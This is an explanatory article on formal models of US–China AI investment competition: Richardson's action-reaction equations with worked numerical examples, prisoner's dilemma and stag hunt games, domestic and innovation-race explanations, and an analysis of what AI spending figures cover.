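# Models of competitive AI investment between states without an agreed endpoint

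## What a model of AI competition between states must explain

An arms race is a sustained, competitive build-up of military capability by rival states in peacetime. Examples include the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. In recent years, politicians and commentators have also described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and China as an arms race. Both countries spend heavily on AI, and American officials often defend the effort by pointing to China. Arms-race models may help explain that spending, but scholars built them for battleships and missiles, and AI differs from both in ways that matter for the models.

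Definitions of an arms race vary. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the economist Ron Smith (2020) describes arms races as enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers that prompt them to acquire military capability competitively. An older definition, from a 1958 essay by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, adds that the build-up results from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". Both definitions require a rival, so a country that is only replacing worn-out equipment is not in an arms race. The strategic scholars Barry Buzan and Eric Herring call such routine upgrading "maintenance" and reserve "arms race" for states that are investing as much as they can, or nearly so. The historian Joseph Maiolo, who reviews these definitions in the introduction to Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson (2016), *Arms Races in International Politics*, concedes that it is hard to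 say at what level of spending maintenance becomes an arms race.

The word "race" can mislead, because arms races lack the clear start and finish lines of athletic ones, as Maiolo points out and Smith repeats. It also suggests that arming is always headlong and irrational, when it may be deliberate and even prudent. In AI, the label may itself affect spending. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared how officials and online publics in the two countries discussed DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. They argue that claims about a race help to authorize spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof that the race is real. If they are right, a modeller cannot treat talk of a race as a neutral description of what states are doing.

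### The basic tools

The political scientist James Fearon notes that arms-race models were among the first formal models in his field. Smith singles out two approaches as especially influential. One treats the rivalry as a two-player game. The other, by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, uses a pair of equations in which each side's arms grow in reaction to the other's. A few ideas recur in both.

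A *stock* is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the number of warships in service or of AI chips in a country's data centers. A *flow* is an amount per period, such as a year's spending. Spending adds to the stock, while wear and obsolescence reduce it. If a country owns computing equipment worth 100 that loses a fifth of its value each year, it must spend 20 a year to keep the stock at 100. A rival that looked only at the spending would mistake this for a build-up. Spending is also an imperfect measure of capability because, as Smith observes, countries differ in how much they must spend to reach a given level. A model must therefore specify whether states respond to what their rivals spend or to what their rivals have.

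A state's *best response* is the choice that best serves its aims, given what its rival does. In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. In models of build-ups over time, an equilibrium is a pair of arms levels at which both sides stop adding or cutting. Either kind of equilibrium can be wasteful or dangerous.

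An equilibrium is *stable* if countries return to it after a disturbance. Suppose two countries each want to hold 10 units of arms plus half of whatever the other holds. If both hold 20, neither wants to change. If one then goes up to 24, the other wants 22, the first then wants only 21, and after a few more rounds both are back near 20, so the equilibrium is stable. Now suppose each country wants one and a half times its rival's holdings, less 10 units. Both are again content at 20, but if one goes up to 22, the other wants 23, the first then wants 24.5, and the build-up never stops. A small cut would similarly lead to further cuts by both.

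This kind of stability differs from *strategic stability*, which has several meanings but often refers to a situation in which neither side has reason to strike first. Richardson connected the two by suggesting that runaway growth in arms could lead to war. Smith adds that such growth could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

### Two games and the security dilemma

Two simple games show why rivals might build even when both would be better off if neither did. In each, countries A and B choose at the same time whether to restrain their AI development or build as fast as they can. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher is better, and the numbers are illustrative.

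The *prisoner's dilemma* is the game that analysts most often apply to arms races:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by restraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by restraining. Building is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore build and get 2 each, although joint restraint would have given them 3 each. Trust alone does not solve this problem, because a country does better by building even when it is certain that its rival will restrain. Either the payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for building, or the game has to repeat, so that each side can respond to the other's building by building in the next round.

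In the *stag hunt*, which some writers call the trust dilemma or assurance dilemma, the 3s and 4s change places:

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. In this version, each country gets 4 if both restrain, 3 if it builds alone, 2 if both build, and 1 if it restrains alone. The game has two equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both build, and which one results depends on what each country expects the other to do. Suppose country A thinks country B will restrain with probability *p*. Restraint then gives A an average payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and building gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the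 better choice when *p* is above one half. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and the worse it is to restrain alone, the more confident A must be that B will restrain.

Reassurance and inspection can be enough in a stag hunt, because each country wants to hold back once it believes the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection helps only if violations have consequences. Mutual building is an equilibrium of both games, so an observer who sees both countries building cannot tell from that alone which game they are in.

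A related problem is the *security dilemma*, in which steps that a state takes to make itself safer can make its rival less safe, and the rival may then arm in reply, even if neither side intends to attack. The American lead in AI illustrates this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented that lead in November 2026 as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that Beijing must feel considerably insecure at the prospect of the United States reaching the most advanced AI first, and that its fear is rational.

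### Three difficulties in the AI case

AI competition has no endpoint that both governments accept. An endpoint is an event or a level of capability at which the competition is over. The space race had one that everybody could recognize, the first Moon landing. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) criticizes Washington for treating the AI competition as having a single finish line and a single victor, when the two countries are not on the same path. The Harvard economist Jason Furman went further in a September 2026 interview with Sweet (*Who’ll win AI race?*, 2026), saying that there is no finish line and so "no such thing as winning the race".

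That is one economist's judgment, and some people in government and industry expect a decisive breakthrough. The disagreement affects how to build a model. If there is an endpoint, the model mainly has to explain how hard each side tries to reach it first. If there is none, the model has to set a value on being ahead in any given year and allow the lead to change hands without either side ever winning outright.

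**Uncertain rival goals.** A government that wants only to be safe and one that wants to dominate may buy the same chips and build the same data centers, so their rivals have to guess at the purpose. Official statements don't settle the question, even when both sides use the same words. At a 2026 summit in Beijing, the American and Chinese governments both endorsed "strategic stability", but they define it differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

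Game theorists call a player's private goals or costs its *type*. States were uncertain about each other's types before AI. Maiolo recounts that in the early 1980s officials in both Washington and Moscow weighed the danger that the nuclear rivalry would spiral until one side attacked out of fear against the opposite danger that a failure to keep pace would invite attack. The right policy depended on what the adversary wanted, so a model in which each side already knows the other's goals leaves out this choice.

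**Spending that is largely private and civilian.** Companies order most of the data centers, whereas governments order warships. To gauge the financial risks of the AI boom, Ferguson assumes in a June 2026 paper that four American companies, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, will make between $4 trillion and $9 trillion of capital investments over five years. These are private companies with shareholders and commercial competitors, so Ferguson describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A standard arms-race model has a single decision-maker for each country and no obvious place for the companies.

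AI is also hard to classify as civilian or military because it is a *general purpose technology*, one with uses across the whole economy, like electricity. The same data center may serve office workers, drug researchers and an air force. To measure the threat, a rival has to estimate the *conversion share*, the fraction of a country's civilian AI capability that should count as military capability, and it may estimate badly. Ferguson quotes press reports that the US military used Claude, a model that Anthropic also sells commercially, as part of its data system for operations in Iran. He thinks these reports almost certainly exaggerate how much AI mattered in the campaign, but almost certainly frighten America's adversaries anyway. The rival's estimate of the conversion share matters more than the true value for predicting its response.

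### Five views of the competition

Models of this competition fall into five broad groups. In action-reaction models, such as Richardson's equations, each state raises its spending in response to what its rival has. Domestic models explain spending by causes inside each country, such as commercial profit, economic growth and the interests of those who receive the money. In finish-line models, states race toward a capability that would give the first to reach it a large and lasting reward. In endless-competition models, there is no final prize, and states spend year after year on their position relative to each other. In stopping models, each state chooses when to halt, and would do so if it trusted its rival to halt too.

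More than one of these five views may hold at once. Maiolo notes that explanations based on technology, domestic politics and action-reaction are not mutually exclusive, and that the reasons an arms race begins may differ from the mechanisms that sustain it. The views still disagree on two questions.

One question is whether a state's AI spending responds to another's at all. The action-reaction view requires that it does, whereas on a strict domestic view the spending would follow much the same course if the rival disappeared. The other question is what changes when a state does not know what its rival wants. On the stopping view, a government that would halt alongside a like-minded rival may keep building against one whose aims it cannot read. In Richardson's equations, by contrast, each side reacts to the arms its rival holds, whatever the rival means to do with them.

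## The action-reaction view: each state answers the other's spending

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a British physicist who did pioneering work on the mathematics of weather. He was a Quaker, and he began trying to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His book on the subject, *Arms and Insecurity*, reached a wide audience only in 1960. Smith says its two main equations have influenced the study of arms races much as supply and demand curves have influenced the study of markets.

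### Richardson's equations

The Richardson model has two countries, A and B, whose arms levels are *x* and *y*. The equations give the rate at which each level changes over time, *t*:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation, dx/dt, is the rate at which A's arms are growing. It is negative when A is cutting its arms and zero when A is holding them steady. This rate is the sum of the three terms on the right side.

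The term *ky* is A's reaction to B. The *reaction coefficient*, *k*, is the amount by which A speeds up its build-up for each unit that B holds. If *k* is 0.3 per year and B holds 100 units, this term adds 30 units a year to A's arms. Some governments have followed rules much like this one. Smith notes that Britain's policy before the First World War was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined.

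The term −*ax* slows A's buildup in proportion to the arms A already has. Richardson called this effect fatigue, meaning the tiredness and expense of keeping up defenses, so *a* is the *fatigue coefficient*. The last term, *g*, is the *grievance term*, which is positive when A is dissatisfied and negative when A is content, according to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*. Since *g* does not depend on what B holds, it also covers any other outside pressure on A's spending, such as commercial demand for AI. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* play the same roles for B.

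To find the equilibrium, set both rates of change to zero. The second equation then gives y = (lx + h)/b. Putting this into the first equation and multiplying by *b* gives abx = klx + kh + bg, and therefore:

x∗ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y∗ = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

The equilibrium is stable if *ab*, the product of the two countries' restraint coefficients, is greater than *kl*, the product of their reaction coefficients. If A goes one unit above its equilibrium level and stays there, B will eventually settle *l*/*b* units higher than before, which justifies an increase of (*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*) units by A. The disturbance dies out only if this product is less than one. Grievances affect where the equilibrium lies but not whether it is stable.

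### A worked example

Suppose both fatigue coefficients are 0.4 per year. The table shows what happens in three cases, in arbitrary units of arms:

| Reaction coefficients (k and l) | A's grievance (g) | B's grievance (h) | A's level | B's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 10 | settles at 100 | settles at 100 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 10 | settles at about 157 | settles at about 143 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

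In the first case, ab − kl is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 and bg + kh is 4 + 3 = 7, so each country's arms settle at 7/0.07 = 100. If neither country reacted to the other, each would settle at 10/0.4 = 25, so three quarters of the arms in this equilibrium are due to mutual reaction.

In the second case, A's grievance has doubled and B's has not changed, yet B adds 43 units. An observer who looked only at B's build-up might wrongly conclude that B had become more hostile. The adjustment is also slow. With these numbers, the two countries' combined arms take about seven years to move halfway to their new level.

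In the third case, *kl* is 0.25, which exceeds *ab*. Two countries that start at 100 would each be at about 230 after five years and 444 after ten. Even in the stable range, the equilibrium is very sensitive to the reaction coefficients. Raising both from 0.3 to 0.39 would move it from 100 to 1,000, so a forecaster would need to estimate them precisely.

Richardson tested the model on the defense budgets of two alliances before the First World War, France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces his data, which show the combined budgets rising from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Richardson assumed that the two alliances had equal coefficients, so the model implies that the combined total grows at a rate proportional to its excess over some threshold. The best fit puts the threshold at about £195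 million. The excess roughly doubled each year, from about £4 million to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million.

Richardson was impressed by this regularity and wrote that foreign politics at the time had "a rather machine-like quality" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point*, 2016). But his straight line passes through only four points. As Smith points out, growth entirely from within each country can produce the same exponential curve, and later statistical work has found only limited evidence of stable Richardson equations.

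### No endpoint and no goals

In the Richardson model, arms can rise, fall or level off, but nothing ends the contest. The countries neither try to maximize anything nor think about what the rival will do next. Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

These omissions make the model attractive for studying AI investment, where both the endpoint and the rivals' goals are uncertain. A modeler needs only a measure of what each side has and a record of how it changes. The grievance term is a crude proxy for goals.

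In the model, a race can also start without an aggressor. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness", meaning a high reaction coefficient rather than a large grievance. Suppose that both reaction coefficients are 0.5, as in the third case above, but both countries are content, with grievance terms of −10. Spending now has an unstable equilibrium at 100 units each. The countries disarm if both start at 90 and race if both start at 110. Two governments that would each be happy to spend less could therefore end up in a race because of their initial spending.

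The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator tried to show that rational governments could still behave much as Richardson described. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (1974), they modeled countries that decide how much of their resources to put into weapons. They derived the value of the weapons from a second model, of a nuclear war in which weapons might not work and take time to have their effect. They found that an equilibrium level of arms exists, and that it is stable if each side chooses its best level while taking the other's as given. In a 1975 paper, Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from the strategies of countries planning for nuclear war.

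This optimizing version explains where the reaction coefficient comes from. The number of missiles a country needs depends on how many would survive an attack and how much damage the survivors could do. There is no obvious equivalent calculation for AI, since nobody knows how many data centers a country needs to offset a hundred of its rival's.

### Richardson-style accounts of AI

Several writers have described AI competition in action-reaction terms, though none of those below fitted their account to data. The clearest statement of the feedback loop is Grace Werner's essay *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024). Werner argues that American AI companies used to emphasize AI's benefits for humanity but came to emphasize the danger of China getting there first. The companies were addressing the US government, but Chinese officials could hear the message too. In Werner's account, the more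 the West presents AI as a winner-take-all contest, the more China feels compelled to speed up, and China's efforts then seem to justify the West's.

Werner supports this view with the dispute over computer chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China. China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and by promoting its own chipmaking tools. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund. The fund looks like a reaction, but it was also China's third round of state-led chip investment in a decade, so China would probably have spent some of the money anyway.

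The essay adds two things to Richardson's model. In Werner's loop, countries react to what their rivals say and forbid as well as to what they have. A country that believes it cannot catch up may also try to stop its rival, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips. In Richardson's equations, a country can respond to a rival's arms only by changing its own.

*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), a preprint that cites Richardson as an inspiration, goes further toward a numerical model. It simulates the United States, China, India, Germany and Russia month by month. Each country has a level of AI development, a level of investment, and a share of the world AI market that depends on its returns relative to the others'. Development grows faster in countries with more investment and a larger market share. Countries with less than 10% of the market tend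 to raise investment fastest, while those with more than 30% are more cautious. A country making heavy losses has a 10% chance of dropping out each month.

In this model, a country reacts to its rivals only when they take market share from it. The model also has no close equivalent of fatigue, because high costs can drive a country out of the race but do not otherwise slow its investment. A country "dominated" a simulation when its returns reached a preset maximum, so several could dominate the same one. The United States did so in all ten reported simulations, China in nine and Germany in seven.

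These results are weak evidence about the real world. All five countries follow the same rules, so the differences between them come from the starting values and chance. For a given level of development, the formula gives lower returns as investment rises, although the text describes the opposite. The program also gave a count of −16 for simulations that ended without a dominant country, which the paper attributes to a small bug. The preprint does show how to extend Richardson's approach to several countries and a commercial market.

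Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, instead drew a diagram of causes and effects. They define AI sovereignty as how much independent control a nation has over its AI technologies. In their diagram, growth in AI creates demand for specialized chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Growth stalls unless the country invests enough to meet that demand. These investments take time, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for the electricity to run them. Clancy and Naugle expect AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve, with rapid growth that levels off as resources run short.

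An adversary can affect this process by posing a threat, which may lead a country to invest more, as in Richardson's model, or by attacking the country's resources directly. As an example of such an attack, Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's attack on two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026. In their model, an arms race might begin if governments come to focus on their AI power relative to an adversary's, whereas in Richardson's model the reaction is always present. Their model is qualitative, and they leave a numerical simulation to future work.

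Richardson's mathematics also appears in AI research unrelated to states. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses two linked equations to describe a contest between attackers and defenders in finance. A dividing line separates starting points that keep the contest contained from those that lead to runaway growth, much like the level of 100 in the example of the two contented countries.

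### What would the equations measure?

To apply the model to AI, one has to decide what *x* and *y* measure. Military budgets are the traditional choice, but the defense analyst Paul Scharre has argued that they do not show an arms race in AI. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), his reasons are that AI is a diffuse general-purpose technology, not a weapon one can count, and that military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending in real arms races. Military budgets also leave out most AI investment, which comes from companies.

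Computing power, or compute, is a better candidate because it is physical and countable and has both civilian and military uses. An essay in Foreign Affairs puts American companies' share of global AI compute at roughly 70% and Chinese companies' share at about 10%. If B is China, its compute is steady when *by* = *lx* + *h*, so with any positive grievance it must hold at least *l*/*b* times as much as the United States. In the worked example, that would be three quarters. For China to settle at one seventh of the US level, as these shares imply, its fatigue coefficient would have to be at least seven times its reaction coefficient.

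The model can explain this in several ways. China may be reacting only weakly to American compute, or something may be holding it back, such as American restrictions on chip exports. The two countries may also be far from equilibrium, in which case China's share should rise. A single measurement of the gap is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A third possible measure is the number and quality of a state's AI models. Clancy and Naugle propose combining a nation's total compute with counts of its latest and earlier generations of frontier models, which they compare to judging an air force by its generations of aircraft. Governments seem to notice individual models. Liu and Widder recount that days after DeepSeek released R1, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". But models arrive irregularly, and a single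 release can change perceptions suddenly, so they fit poorly into equations in which arms change smoothly.

The two sides may also react to different things. Smith notes that *x* and *y* need not be the same kind of variable, as when castle builders competed with the makers of siege equipment. The United States might react to Chinese models while China reacts to American chips. The equations can easily include this difference, but it makes them harder to test, because an analyst who can choose among many pairs of measures will probably find one that fits the equations.

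The outcome also depends on whether states respond to their rival's spending or to the gap between that spending and their own. Richardson found that a version in which A's reaction depends on *y* − *x* is always stable, but he rejected it as an adequate description because arms races do occur. It is worth revisiting for AI because officials talk so much about leads. Suppose each country in the worked example (with fatigue of 0.4 and grievance of 10) wants to be 20 units ahead and reacts to any shortfall with a coefficient of 0.3. Both would settle at 40, with neither ahead. Spending therefore need not grow without limit even if both governments are determined to lead, as long as something else holds it back.

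### What would hold spending back?

In Richardson's model, that restraint comes from fatigue, but Smith points out that the fatigue coefficient has at least three possible meanings. It could represent a budget limit (Richardson's view), the speed at which a country moves toward the level of arms it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. The equations look the same in each case but can lead to different predictions.

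If cheap capital from technology companies eased the budget limit in the first case of the worked example, lowering both fatigue coefficients from 0.4 to 0.3, *ab* would equal *kl*. There would then be no equilibrium, and each country would add 10 units every year indefinitely.

On the adjustment reading, the same fall would have a much smaller effect. Suppose each country wants to hold 25 units plus three quarters of what its rival has, and closes the gap between its actual and desired levels at a rate of 0.4 per year. Then dx/dt = 0.4(25 + 0.75y − x), which expands to 0.3y − 0.4x + 10, the equation in the worked example. If the rate falls to 0.3, the reaction and grievance terms shrink along with the fatigue term, so both countries still settle at 100 but take longer to get there.

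Both readings are plausible for AI. Companies have to raise money and wait for chips, buildings and power. Bureaucratic inertia seems a poor description of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, though it may fit defense ministries.

The physical limits that Clancy and Naugle emphasize behave differently from all three. In Richardson's equations, each additional unit of arms slows further growth by the same amount. A shortage of electricity might have little effect until a country nears its limit, then stop growth almost entirely. Early on, the country would appear to be in a runaway race.

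*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) notes that Richardson's model comes from an era when arms races took years, and adds a time lag and nonlinear terms to it. In the basic equations, a delay in noticing what the rival has slows the adjustment but does not make a stable equilibrium unstable. A delay in feeling one's own costs is more dangerous, because a country that orders data centers long before it has to pay for them or find the electricity may build far more than it can sustain and then have to cut back.

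### More than two countries

A race that is stable between two countries can become unstable when a third joins. *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson's Model* (Martins, 2021) extends the equations to any number of countries. If *n* identical countries all react to one another, the system is stable only when *a* is greater than (*n* − 1)*k*. In the worked example, *a* is 0.4 and *k* is 0.3, so two countries are stable. With three, each country reacts to two rivals, so (*n* − 1)*k* rises to 0.6 and spending grows without limit. Martins concludes that no international system can remain stable with an arbitrary number of actors.

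This result assumes that every new country is a full rival of all the others. If each country instead split its reaction between two rivals, with a coefficient of 0.15 for each, the total would still be 0.3 and the system would remain stable. Allies may reduce a country's need to build. Clancy and Naugle expect some nations to use their allies' AI instead of pursuing AI sovereignty. More countries entering AI could therefore make the competition either more or less stable, depending on whose side they are on.

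### Increasing returns

Brito and Intriligator (1999) raised a more basic objection 25 years after their paper on nuclear arms. In *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, they argue that scholars should replace the Richardson model, which assumes constant or diminishing returns, because weapons production has come to have increasing returns to scale. An industry has increasing returns to scale if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Software is a good example, since the first copy may cost a great deal to write and later copies cost almost nothing. Brito and Intriligator attribute the change in weapons production to the growing importance of information, electronics, computers and software.

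With increasing returns, there can be more than one stable equilibrium. Suppose a large AI program is worthwhile for a country only if its rival has more than 50 units. The country then wants 90 units, and otherwise it wants 20. If both countries hold 20, neither wants to change, and the same is true if both hold 90. Both are better off at 20, because they spend less and are equally matched either way.

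This changes what an arms control agreement can achieve. In the stable case of Richardson's model, a one-time cut has no lasting effect. If both countries in the worked example cut from 100 to 40, they would gradually return to 100. In the example with increasing returns, a cut from 90 to 40 would take both countries below the threshold, and they would then cut to 20 without further agreement.

Smith explains that increasing returns can also strengthen the dominant country in its chosen technology and give the others a reason to compete by different means, such as terrorism. Brito and Intriligator add that countries may specialize and trade weapons with each other, or a third country may sell to both sides. In a follow-up paper, *Arms Races* (2000), Intriligator and Brito suggest that a better theory might come from repeated games in which the players learn about each other.

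Whether AI has increasing returns depends on the part of AI in question. A trained model is software, so a country that has paid to train one can use copies in its offices, laboratories and armed forces without paying for the training again. Size also helps, according to Foreign Affairs, because American companies' large share of compute lets them train bigger models and absorb the cost of serving customers in ways that Chinese competitors cannot easily match.

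Running the copies takes resources, however. Clancy and Naugle observe that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need far more computing power to run than earlier chatbots did. They also note that each new generation of models is much harder to train than the last, and that electricity and water limit growth. These are reasons to expect diminishing returns, at least as a country approaches its limits.

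Rivals may also gain from a country's scale. Werner pointed out in 2024 that Meta was releasing its models' weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) for anyone to download, and that knowledge of training methods spreads easily between laboratories. When a rival can copy a model, one country's spending lowers the other's costs. Neither Richardson's equations nor the simple picture of a leader pulling ahead accounts for this effect.

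## The domestic view: civilian and commercial motives drive AI spending

The German political scientist Dieter Senghaas (2013) recalls arguing in the late 1960s and early 1970s that the American and Soviet arms build-ups were each "primarily internally determined", and that action and reaction between the two countries mattered far less than people usually claimed. He attributed the pressure to arm to a military-industrial-scientific-bureaucratic complex, in which political leaders, companies, the armed forces and scientists worked together.

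Senghaas called this tendency "armament autism", using "autism" in an older sense to describe a system so self-absorbed that it loses touch with the outside world. He thought international politics was especially prone to it, because governments find it much harder to test their beliefs against reality abroad than at home.

In terms of Richardson's equations, Senghaas was claiming that the reaction coefficients are small and that most of the growth in arms comes from the grievance term, which covers every cause other than the rival's arms. Unlike a strict domestic view, his claim does not require the coefficients to be zero.

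The argument needs some adjustment for AI. Cold War governments paid for the missiles, so the companies that made them needed a threat to justify the next order. Most of the companies now building data centers hope to sell AI to businesses and the public, so the pursuit of profit could explain much of the spending even without a foreign rival. Governments also have domestic motives, including economic growth, industrial policy, national prestige and agencies' desire for larger budgets.

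### An innovation race

Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, reject the arms-race label for AI as a whole. Like Scharre, they argue that AI is not a weapon and that military spending on it is too low to count as an arms race. They add that the competition is largely over research at big technology companies, which does not follow a military logic. They leave open whether a narrower race is under way in autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator.

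The two researchers later joined Stefka Schmid and Christian Reuter of PEASEC, a research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, to write *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025). The four studied 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They concluded that the three powers are in a "geopolitical innovation race", a competition for technological supremacy between networks of companies, states and research institutions that also cooperate. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, a German summary of the article, set out four features of such a race. The table contrasts them with an arms race:

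| Feature | Arms race | Geopolitical innovation race |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | One side's gain is the other's loss | Uncertain, with some joint gains from cooperation |
| Actors | Each state acts as a unit | States steer networks of companies, agencies and universities |
| Motives | Security | Security, economic gain and status |
| Technology | A weapon | A key technology whose meaning governments leave open |

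The strategy papers mix the two kinds of payoff. All three powers treat talent, patents and research results as national assets. American targets for semiconductor production and Chinese incentives for early investment reflect a belief in first-mover advantage. But the papers also praise international standards and fair competition. The EU favors cooperation most, while the United States emphasizes leadership and relative advantage.

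The networks also differ between the US, China and the EU. American papers credit a free-market ecosystem, which one calls the envy of the world. Chinese papers describe a network of ministries, provinces and leading companies, and promote regional clusters and national champions. The EU puts more weight on regulation and legal liability throughout an AI system's life.

Security is a common theme, but rarely the only one. American papers present security and economic growth as intertwined. Chinese papers combine global supremacy, economic spillovers and civil-military fusion, China's policy of using civilian industry to modernize its armed forces. Some Chinese documents mention AI weapons such as "killer bees", but China, the United States and the EU all more often describe AI as a key technology. The EU stresses AI's potential for social change, China for economic transformation and the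 United States for growth.

This is better evidence of how governments justify AI policy than of why they spend. The reason a government gives, whether jobs or a rival, may not be its main one. The strategy papers that the German summary cites also date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the current data center boom. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge one later change: since 2025, under the second Trump administration, the American government and industry have grown closer, which suggests a move toward more state-directed innovation.

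An innovation race only partly fits the domestic view, because countries are still competing with each other. Diehl and Lambach regard leadership in AI as a status symbol that helps determine a country's place in the international hierarchy. That place depends on what other countries have, so a government that funds AI for prestige is reacting to its rivals even if it does not fear them.

Diehl and Lambach's history supports both views. They attribute the competition mainly to interaction and learning between the United States and China, which sped up from about 2017. Although Americans described China's AI strategy of that year as a "Sputnik moment", the first Trump administration abandoned its predecessor's AI plans, cut funding for AI research, and took few concrete steps until it founded a military AI center in 2018. Meanwhile, many American companies began moving research abroad, partly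 because of stricter immigration rules, which is hard to see as part of a coordinated national build-up.

Diehl and Lambach also give an example of organizational interest. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank with close ties to the American defense industry, helped popularize the phrase "AI arms race". Its former chief executive Robert Work helped create a Pentagon strategy that gave AI a central role. This fits the pattern Senghaas described, although such ties do not make the think tank's warnings wrong.

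### A general purpose technology

The economic argument against arms-race models is that growth from AI is not zero-sum. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay in Harding, Turobov and colleagues' collection on the limits of the metaphor, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), classes AI with electricity and telecommunications as a general purpose technology, a kind of innovation that drives economic growth. A country with electric light loses nothing when its neighbor installs it too, and may gain a richer customer, but it becomes less safe when its neighbor installs missiles.

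According to the essay, AI looks like a contest between nations partly because the leading companies are competing for market share, which is close to a zero-sum game. Observers then project this competition onto the companies' home countries.

The action-reaction process in arms-race models can also occur between companies in the same country. Suppose Microsoft builds more data centers because Amazon has done so, and Amazon responds by building more of its own. Total American spending rises without any action by China, and an official in Beijing who sees only the total could easily mistake the increase for a national build-up.

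The essay also points out how much countries depend on one another for components, which make up about two thirds of world trade in manufactured goods. Few companies make the most specialized ones, and all the equipment for a national digital infrastructure requires traded parts. In Richardson's model, by contrast, countries build their arms separately and affect each other only through fear.

However, a technology can benefit everyone and still change the balance of power. If AI makes one country 30% stronger and its rival 10% stronger, both have gained, but the rival may feel less safe. Interdependence can also make countries less secure. The Bennett School essay itself accuses the United States of using its control of global infrastructure to punish those who do not fall in line with its interests. That gives other countries, even American allies, a security reason to develop their own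 AI.

### What the spending figures cover

If commerce drives AI spending, most of the money should come from companies, and the available figures suggest that it does. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, brings together several of them:

| Amount | What it covers | What it leaves out or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
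| More than $300 billion (2025) | Investment by large American cloud companies in data centers, computing and other infrastructure | Leaves out Chinese companies and may include ordinary cloud capacity |
| More than $48 billion (2025) | Private investment in defense | Leaves out government budgets and includes much besides AI |
| $7.7 billion (January to October 2025) | Venture-backed defense startups in the United States and Europe | Leaves out China and established contractors, and includes much besides AI |
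| About $53 billion (2018 to 2022) | Pentagon contracts with large technology companies | Leaves out later contracts and may include ordinary computing services |
| About €381 billion (2025) | All defense spending in the EU | Does not show AI's share |

The cloud companies' 2025 investment was about 28 times as large as the Pentagon's contracts with technology companies, which average less than $11 billion a year. Even if the contracts had tripled in value since 2022, they would have equaled only about a tenth of that investment. The companies must expect most of their revenue to come from other customers.

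Adding these figures together would probably count some money twice. Venture funding for defense startups is one kind of private defense investment, so the $7.7 billion probably overlaps with the $48 billion. Public and private money can overlap too. If the Pentagon pays a company $1 billion for cloud services and the company spends the money on a data center, a total that includes both payments counts the same billion twice. State investment funds, such as the $47.5 billion semiconductor fund that China announced in 2024, can create the same problem. When a fund buys shares in a chipmaker that then builds a factory, the money may be counted as both state and company investment.

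Announcements also differ from spending, and accounts of a single announcement can give very different figures. Bego writes that JPMorgan Chase would invest $10 billion a year in American national security and resilience, while the title of the bank's press release refers to a $1.5 trillion initiative.

None of these figures isolates what the American, Chinese or European governments spend on AI, whether through research grants or defense budgets, and none gives a total for China. Fitting Richardson's equations requires the same measure for both rivals over many years. Such data are hard to compile, partly because it is unclear what to count. A defense ministry may buy AI as part of a drone or logistics system without listing it separately in its budget. In China, public and private money are hard to separate because the state and the armed forces are major patrons and customers of technology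 companies.

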